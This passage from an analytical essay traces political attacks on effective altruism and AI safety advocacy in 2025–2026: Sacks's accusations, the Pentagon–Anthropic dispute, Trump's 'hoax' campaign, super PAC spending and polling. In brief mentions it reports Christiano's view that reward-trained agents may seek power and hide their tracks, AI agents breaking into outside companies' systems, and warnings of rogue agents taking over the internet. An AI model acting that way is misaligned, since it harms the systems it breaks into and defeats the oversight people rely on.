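These writers would probably have attacked Anthropic whatever its leaders had said, and nobody can know how many readers believed the denials and lost interest. Distancing may also have helped people with weaker ties work with allies who disliked the movement. For anyone with ties as well documented as the Amodeis', though, it seems to have done more harm than good, because it did not deter determined critics and let them add a charge of concealment.

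### Saying it openly

By 2026 effective altruism's organisations had chosen to be more open. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saw the year's criticism as a chance to explain the movement because "people are curious to learn about us now". He conceded that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them. He also said it was wrong to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health and development had received much more of its money for years.

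Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the US AI Safety Institute had caused a dispute in 2024, went much further when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but said these numbers described his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

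OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of the work of AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. He reasoned that each improvement after that would also improve the AI systems doing the research. Within six months, those systems might make more progress in algorithms than people had made in nearly a decade, and he believed the result would be superintelligence.

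His other step was that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. Recent incidents suggested to him that this risk was not just theoretical. Unless companies found more robust ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend, he expected humanity to permanently lose control of a superintelligence, in which case "most people could die".

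Christiano did not think OpenAI or the AI industry in general was on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also said publicly that developers should slow down if necessary.

This resembles Wei Dai's suggestion that anyone who backs OpenAI should keep a public right to criticise it, although criticising a company when joining it is easier than continuing to do so for years. Christiano was less open about his affiliations in his statement and did not mention effective altruism or longtermism, the associations that NIST employees had reportedly objected to in 2024.

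Openness did not protect everyone from suspicion. The same month, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and warned on social media that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. More than 100 million people reportedly read his post within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt, but thought his resignation was part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel mainly argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the industry. That does undermine the story of a programmer who suddenly became afraid, but it is no reason to think Coxon was wrong about the danger. He also left two months before he would have received his shares.

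Wang (2026) made a similar argument in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. The article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, concerned *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Wang described a "premeditated effort" and linked one organiser to effective altruism through a forum account opened in 2015 and a conference talk in 2016.

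Collecting the letter's 1,300 signatures took deliberate organising, and the letter named the two nonprofits that helped. Wang's evidence shows that people with ties to effective altruism campaigned for something they openly wanted. That is a much weaker accusation than having a hidden agenda, and readers can judge it by deciding whether they agree with the letter.

Attacks on the movement also did not stop the public from worrying about AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, may well explain more of this worry than anything advocates said. Still, the poll suggests that by 2026 an advocate who mentioned extinction was less likely to sound like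 a crank.

### Too close to the companies

Wang and Goertzel thought effective altruists were trying to stop AI, but Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that they were too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future to do so, and that "humanists" should take the lead. Opponents of SB 1047 had treated Hendrycks as one of the movement's agents, but he evidently did not see himself as part of a single movement with the utilitarians at AI companies. He warned in the same magazine that they might risk human extinction to create a universe of blissful AIs.

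Money is the most concrete part of this criticism. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Torres expected the company's stock-market listing to bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Some of that money would probably go to groups that study AI companies or lobby to regulate them, which would give those groups a reason to want Anthropic to do well. Moskovitz promised to give away any returns from Anthropic, which answered the charge that he wanted to get richer but doesn't remove the conflict of interest for the organisations that receive the money.

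The movement also had personal ties to Anthropic. As of 2025, Robinson, the head of the movement's central organisation, was one of the trustees who can choose some of Anthropic's directors, so he helped oversee a company that other effective altruists were trying to restrain. A trustee with no shares could use the position to make Anthropic safer, and some of Anthropic's strongest critics are effective altruists. But outsiders have little way of telling whether such a trustee is being firm with the company.

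The events of 2023 give Williams's argument some support. Toner and McCauley, who had no shares in OpenAI, lost to employees and investors, most of whom had a financial stake in the company. By 2026, many people in and around effective altruism stood to gain from Anthropic's success in much the same way. If a future board had to choose between safety and the company's value, some of these people would have a reason to side with the shareholders.

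Effective altruists would find it hard to satisfy both groups of critics. If they left the AI companies and campaigned against them, they would confirm Wang's belief that they want to slow AI down. If they stayed, Williams would still doubt that they could slow it down.

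## The suspicion as a government and campaign message, 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, mostly investors, founders and commentators accused AI safety advocates of a hidden agenda, along with a few politicians such as Ted Cruz. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency, some of those investors gained influence over federal AI policy. By September 2026, the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name and Trump was calling the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax. Three months earlier, he had asked AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

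### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the technology podcast "All-In", was the White House's AI czar during the first year of Trump's second term. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described his approach as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China rather than catastrophe as the overriding threat.

In mid-October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

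Anthropic did support some state rules, but the claim that it was "principally responsible" does not fit well with how California's laws came about. Anthropic did not sponsor SB 1047 and gave the bill only lukewarm support, after legislators had weakened it. Regulatory capture also requires a rule to hurt a company's rivals more than it hurts the company. SB 53 put its main duties on frontier companies like Anthropic and largely left small startups alone.

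Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the accusation and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance. Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board in early 2023, also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

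Fortune reported that a month later Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a shadowy network of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025). He named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz.

Open Philanthropy had paid for a lot of AI safety research and advocacy, and public grant records list much of it. But Sacks needed to show that this money had made people distrust AI, and fears about jobs or privacy can cause that distrust without foundation funding.

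Together, the two accusations resemble Andreessen's 2023 story of the Baptists and bootleggers. In them, Anthropic is the bootlegger that profits from the rules, and the advocates are Baptists paid by a billionaire. Unlike Andreessen, the person making these accusations ran AI policy for the president.

Gizmodo (2025) described a New York Times report that Sacks himself held more than 430 investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while shaping policy on both, and said that he tried to discredit the reporting. Dismissing Anthropic's views on regulation because of its financial interest would therefore mean dismissing Sacks's views too. It would be better to treat both with some caution and then look at the regulation itself.

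### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had a similar suspicion about its own critics. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a sponsor of SB 1047. Some of these groups had opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure. The company wanted to know who was funding the nonprofits and whether they were working with Musk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas the same week that Sacks attacked Anthropic. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) covered the two episodes together because both men alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics.

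OpenAI had a better reason to ask about funding than Sacks did. Musk was suing the company and ran a competitor, so secret payments from him could have been relevant to the case. But responding to a subpoena takes a small nonprofit time and money regardless of the result, and other groups can see that they might face the same burden if they criticise OpenAI. The groups' complaint is therefore fair even if Kwon sincerely suspected Musk. A list of donors also could not have settled whether OpenAI's restructuring was a good idea.

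### Leading the Future

In August 2025, opponents of AI regulation launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give the money to candidates). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, and describes its aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI.

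Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists contributions of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. According to Gage, the donors believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override the states' AI laws.

Some of these people had been on Altman's side in 2023. Conway had urged him to fight the board, Brockman had resigned in protest, and Chris Lehane, who advised Altman during the crisis and now ran OpenAI's global affairs, helped found the super PAC. This is the clearest personal link between the crisis and the later campaign against AI rules. But it is weak evidence that the crisis led to the campaign, because all of them had money or careers in AI and could have opposed regulation anyway, as Andreessen had since before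 the firing.

Brockman's spending is also hard to reconcile with the argument that regulation protects established companies. OpenAI was one of the most established AI companies, so if its president believed the argument, he was spending $25 million to remove one of his own company's advantages.

### Hegseth and "defective altruism"

Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, to the US military since June 2024. In contract talks, the company accepted every lawful national security use except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted no exceptions.

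On 27 February 2026, after months of talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the post, which the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Department of War* reproduced in full, Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He wrote that their "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions, and he called the company's philosophy "defective altruism".

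He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and gave the Pentagon up to six months to find a replacement for Claude.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of having a hidden agenda over two exceptions it wanted in a contract, but Anthropic had asked for both openly. He was right that the company wanted a say in how the military used its product, and people can reasonably think that elected officials should decide such things.

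The exceptions also had little to do with effective altruism. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights. It said that, as far as it knew, neither exception had affected a single government mission. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, called the exceptions "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026).

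Effective altruists on the forum disagreed about the attention. One had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another thought this was virtue signalling by people who already had a public relations problem with half of American politics. A third pointed out that Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons on principle and was saying only that the technology wasn't ready.

The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the company would challenge the letter in court. He also said that it covered only customers' use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, a much narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced.

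Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon relied on two different legal rules. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the other case, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

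Katsas's point is about whether a supplier will deliver what the customer thinks it has bought, and would apply equally to a supplier with no interest in philosophy. The dispute was still open in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

### The AI leaders ask for a slowdown

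Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 set off a week of argument. On 11 September the hosts of "All-In" spent much of an episode portraying the alarm as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that they suggested it was a "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the coming election and growing competition from open-source AI.

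The next day the heads of the largest AI laboratories called for a slowdown themselves. Berkowitz (2026) gives the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Eastern time Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of frontier models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. An hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path.

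In October 2023, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun accused Altman and Hassabis of exaggerating the risk to bring about regulation. Once Altman had sided with Amodei, Sacks made the same accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic. Late on Saturday night, he dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, it would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a psyop timed for the election.

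This was a better argument than the Doomer Industrial Complex because it included a test that could prove Sacks wrong. Toner's 2023 paper had relied on much the same idea, that a company's promise is more believable when it requires a sacrifice. But the test is better at confirming sincerity than disproving it. A company that slows down alone gives up money and position, which is good evidence that it means what it says. A company that refuses may be insincere, or it may sincerely want a slowdown that also binds its competitors.

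Amodei had partly answered the objection that China would catch up. He wrote that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed, and that slowing down more than that would create a serious national security risk. Sacks and Trump could still think he had misjudged the size of the lead.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump's first reaction was fairly mild. Over the weekend he said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

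On Monday 14 September 2026, Donald Trump posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social. He called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

That day Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a live interview at a conference run by the "All-In" podcast and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax."

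Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. His question undermines Sacks's claim of regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules because they will make it richer. If Trump was right that the rules would hurt the companies seeking them, those companies were acting against their own interests, which is usually a reason to take a warning more seriously.

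Early that week, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Sacks again spoke of a Doomer Industrial Complex, which he said also included former Biden officials. By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

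Forlini explained the tactic as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all just agreed with Amodei, and they had little in common politically. Effective altruism was a far easier target than four rival laboratories, though its influence could hardly explain why Musk had agreed.

White House spokesperson Kush Desai described the administration's closeness to the industry differently, telling Axios that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that open communication with technology leaders had helped widen America's lead.

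### The memo

A Trump political adviser who did not work in the White House wrote a memo about effective altruism that began to circulate there in the week of 21 September. According to Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, the adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". The mention of shrimp refers to some effective altruists' concern for the welfare of farmed animals.

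The memo named both Amodeis among the people who had built the movement's network, and called their family and professional connections "The Anthropic knot". It also listed things likely to offend conservatives, including abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them directly to Dario Amodei.

Some of this had a basis. The Amodeis did have ties to the movement, and effective altruists do argue that people should care more about foreigners, animals and future generations. But the list had little to do with AI policy. It explained why a conservative might dislike effective altruists without helping readers judge whether an AI agent might take over the internet.

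Anthropic's leaders had already denied belonging to the movement, and Amodei had written about the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. These replies were unlikely to help much, because the hostility was partly personal. When Anthropic staff had asked months earlier about meeting the president, White House officials advised against it, and one official told Axios that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

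### No mention of OpenAI's board

The people running this campaign don't seem to have used the firing of Altman, though they would have had every reason to if it had become the standard proof that effective altruists can't be trusted. Hegseth did not mention it in his February post. Neither did Sacks in the accusations that Pietsch quoted, although he was arguing that people connected with Anthropic hid their motives. Curi and Caputo reported that the memo mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, but they did not report any mention of OpenAI's directors.

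Reporters who explained the movement to new readers also left out the board. Scribner's history covers the movement's growth in the 2010s, the FTX fraud, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The grant came with the board seat that Toner later held, but Scribner did not describe what happened on the board.

Altman's firing may have become an awkward example. Witnesses at Musk's trial had given sworn testimony about Altman's honesty a few months earlier. Altman had also just endorsed Amodei's slowdown, so a speaker who cast him as the victim of doomers in 2023 would have had to explain why he agreed with them in 2026.

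### Distrust on the left and the right

Trump's opponents did not necessarily trust effective altruists or AI companies. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what technology leaders had to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity, and noted that those leaders were seeking to shape the controls.

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced the movement because it justified the wealth-hoarding oligarchy they wanted to build. On this view, effective altruists are dangerous because they are too useful to technology billionaires, whereas Sacks thought they were trying to stop the industry. Gyauch-Lewis treated the Pentagon's "Americanism" post as the start of the conflict and called it seemingly unprompted, overlooking both Hegseth's attack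 in February and the calls for a slowdown two days before the post.

Citation Needed criticized effective altruists in 2023 for trying to turn enormously complex questions about doing good into impartial equations. Someone can fully accept this criticism and still want AI companies to report their accidents.

Axios also quoted a Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur who called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and its claims about AI safety "bullshit". The donor had invested in an AI company, so the remark is better evidence of bipartisan support for the industry's version of the charge than of views on the left.

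Some people on the right disliked Trump's campaign. In an October article for the right-wing magazine The New American, *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, Kyrylenko (2026) objected to Trump's attacks on people who resisted AI. Kyrylenko accepted that Trump saw AI as a matter of economic and national security, but argued that technological ambitions did not override constitutional rights.

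### What the administration did about the risk

The administration's policy was more cautious than its slogans. In May 2026, White House officials were so alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too dangerous to release publicly, that they considered government oversight of frontier models before release. An early plan allowed 90 days for a review. Industry leaders and Sacks, who had left the White House but now co-chaired the president's science council, warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could help China catch up. Trump weakened the plan.

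Trump's executive order of 2 June asked companies to voluntarily share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that the order also asked companies to help choose "trusted partners" who would get the models early to strengthen their defences against hackers. Several departments would set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

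Biden's 2023 order was stricter in that companies had to report their safety tests, but Trump asked for more access, since government staff could examine the models directly before their public release. Cruz had seen Biden's reporting rules as part of a plan for government control of AI. By that standard, the request from Trump, a fellow Republican, was at least as suspicious.

In early October, after the hoax campaign, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) named Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Hashim and Irwin reported that the force commissioned a study of AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models at its first meeting. It also assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

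A month earlier, Michael had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. Incident reporting is one of safety advocates' mildest proposals, and Toner had recommended it in 2024. Opponents had long said such measures were a cover for something bigger, but Michael evidently did not think that organising incident reporting committed him to effective altruism.

One way to reconcile this is that the administration objected less to testing and reporting than to a slowdown or to rules that Congress or the states might impose. Or Trump may have said one thing in public while his officials worried about another. Either way, his hoax posts don't reliably show which safety measures his government would accept.

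Members of Congress from both parties were also interested in acting. In the week before Amodei's essay, lawmakers begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to respond to the threat from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems, but many people who disagreed with him also supported legislation. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, and Leading the Future still spent $200,000 supporting his re-election.

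It was less certain that this common ground would last. Basu reported that people inside AI laboratories feared warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump and make AI safety a test of party loyalty.

### The midterm elections

Sacks had endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the elections by 6 November. Safety and populist groups opposed to the industry accounted for $44.4 million of that, and groups aligned with the industry for $27.9 million.

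The safety and populist groups wanted somewhat different things. Public First, a network that supported both Democrats and Republicans, wanted binding rules for frontier companies because advanced AI could be catastrophic. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. The populists, whose backers included teachers' unions and technology workers, thought the main problem was who controlled AI. One of their groups said it wanted "to make AI money politically toxic", presumably including Anthropic's.

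That $40 million is better evidence for Sacks's charge than anything he cited in 2025, because a leading AI company was paying to elect people who would regulate its industry. Anthropic might have expected to benefit from the rules, and voters could reasonably consider that. But the company was supporting a position it had argued for in public, and OpenAI's president was funding the other side.

Leading the Future's donors were losing enthusiasm by then. The group reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. A spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted giving it money. After OpenAI's staff protested, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation, apparently separate from the $25 million he and his wife had already given. Lovely (2026) described this in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drawing on the company's internal messages. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees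 had threatened to resign in 2023 unless the board brought Brockman and Altman back, and some of them used their influence against Brockman three years later.

The super PAC Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who supports AI regulation, out of Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counted, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Most of its wins came in safe seats.

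Two populist groups opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now be able to propose AI laws in Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception.

Gage warned against reading too much into these results, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the populists' targets were Republicans. Public First backed candidates in both parties over AI safety, and they mostly won or lost along party lines, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than AI did.

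Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. The results show that opposition to the industry had spread far beyond the people Sacks accused of organising it. They are not an endorsement of effective altruism, because most people who voted against a data centre were probably thinking about electricity, water or noise rather than human extinction.

Calling AI safety a hoax or a billionaires' plot did not help the industry's candidates enough to overcome a bad year for Republicans. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it was preparing for 2028.

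## How much of the change can be traced to the crisis

If Altman's firing turned people against modest AI safety proposals, opinion of effective altruism or of AI regulation should have worsened soon after November 2023. Opponents of new rules should have kept citing the firing, and proposals made in 2024 should have met more hostility than similar ones made in 2023. The claim is doubtful if opinion barely changed, if it was already falling, or if something else easily explains the hostility.

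The general public has to be considered separately from the people who run technology companies or write laws, because most of the public knew nothing about effective altruism.

### Public awareness of effective altruism

The best figures on public awareness of effective altruism come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the movement's own surveys. People often claim to know a term because they recognise the words in it. About 8% of American adults, for example, say they have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities made up. The organisation therefore asks people to explain what effective altruism means.

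Neither FTX's collapse nor the OpenAI crisis seems to have made effective altruism widely known. In a 2022 survey of 6,130 people, conducted before FTX collapsed, 19% claimed to have heard of the movement, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks of whether they had. According to *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, about 16% claimed to know of it on 6 October 2023, six weeks before the firing, and between 1% and 3% really did. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and found that 12% claimed to know of it and 1% to 2% really did.

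These low figures also limit what polls can show. If 1% of adults know what effective altruism is, a typical poll of 1,000 people includes about ten of them, far too few to reveal whether the firing changed their minds. In the much larger 2025 survey, 65% to 70% of those who knew the movement viewed it positively. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower than people who hadn't, but the reported results don't include the same comparison for Altman's firing.

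Effective altruists had certainly heard about the crisis. Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 of them between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, and 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied with their community. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers reported in *Updates on community health survey results* that FTX was a very important reason for 13% of those 304, and OpenAI for 4%. The OpenAI crisis should have been fresher in their minds, since it was only weeks old and FTX had collapsed a year earlier. Average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, slightly below the 6.99 recorded shortly after FTX failed.

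In the same survey, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the movement's ideas. The survey report linked this mainly to FTX. But members who had left in disgust probably didn't answer, and the feelings of effective altruists are a poor guide to those of their opponents.

### What voters thought after the firing

In one poll about the crisis, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed 1,238 registered voters on 29 and 30 November 2023. Its *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reports that 59% thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, while 13% thought it reduced that need. This is the opposite of what the turning-point claim predicts.

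However, this poll is weak evidence that the crisis changed anyone's mind. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported an earlier poll for the same institute, from July 2023, in which 56% of voters already supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% opposed one. The questions differ, but the numbers are so similar that many people may have been repeating views they already held about regulation.

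The institute also asked voters about effective accelerationists, and after being told that they wanted to do everything possible to speed up AI, 65% viewed them unfavourably and 13% favourably. The published findings don't include a matching question about effective altruists, so the poll can't show which side of the supposed battle voters trusted less.

The polling company YouGov provides a better before-and-after measure. It has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, as OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave, 43% of 1,989 adults were (YouGov, 2023). A year later, MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI?* reported a figure of 36% among 1,110 adults. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in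 June.

The fall from 43% to 36% is the only trend in public opinion that might support the claim that the crisis was a turning point. The crisis could have led fewer people to believe warnings about AI by making those who gave them look foolish. But nobody polled in the months just after the crisis, when a drop it caused should have appeared. Americans also had a year to get used to ChatGPT without a catastrophe, which could also explain the fall. Effective altruism can't have changed many minds if only one or two in a hundred Americans knew what it was.

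Distrust of AI also doesn't imply distrust of people who want to make it safer, since someone who thinks AI is unsafe may well want more testing. Trust in AI was already falling before the crisis. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) found that 39% of adults thought AI was safe and secure in July 2023, nine points fewer than in November 2022. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). The firing probably didn't cause the large increases, because they came after the 2024 survey.

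### Three polls on SB 1047

Polls on SB 1047 gave contradictory results, mainly because pollsters described the bill differently. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 59% in favour and 20% against in a poll of 1,000 California voters on 9 July 2024. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against among 1,005 likely voters polled from 9 to 12 August.

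Rosenblatt's question to voters said that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. It gave no argument for the bill and did not mention that the bill's main duties applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

The AI Policy Institute ran the fairest of the three polls jointly with Dean Ball, who had written a month earlier that the bill's sponsors wanted to control AI development. They agreed on wording that described the bill and gave both sides' arguments. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of the 1,018 likely voters polled on 13 and 14 September supported the bill and 25% opposed it. In the main question, the opponents' argument was that the bill could concentrate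 power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, with no mention of effective altruism.

Between the August and September polls, opinion went from 18 points against the bill to 37 points in favour. Legislators had softened the bill in between, but few voters can have followed the amendments. More likely, most had no firm opinion and responded to whatever the pollster told them. The hidden-agenda charge might have influenced them too, but these polls did not test it.

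In the July poll, people who worked in technology supported the bill by 64% to 17%, so the views of investors and founders don't necessarily represent the whole industry. However, the technology workers were a small part of the sample, and many of them didn't work on AI. In a separate YouGov survey, people who had ever worked in the industry were about as likely as adults overall to be concerned that some technology would end the human race (43% compared with 41%).

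### Public opinion in 2026

Worry about AI was very common by the time the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism. In the Politico poll, which surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Public First, a London company that shares its name with the American political network Anthropic funds, conducted the poll.

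The poll also found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill everyone really believed it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. This suspicion concerns company leaders, and there is no matching figure from 2023.

Many people who distrusted those leaders still wanted rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI development. In another poll in October, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

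Until that summer, though, few voters made AI a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Gage reports that in a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The questions differ too much to measure the increase, but before 2026 legislators could probably ignore the majorities who supported AI rules more safely than the size of those majorities suggests.

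### Investors and policymakers

The claim that the crisis was a turning point is most believable for investors, founders and officials, many of whom followed it closely. There seems to be no survey that asked them about effective altruism or AI safety proposals both before and after the crisis. Startup Snapshot (2023) surveyed people in the startup world just after Altman returned. It asked whether the firing would hurt OpenAI's position, but not whom they blamed for the firing.

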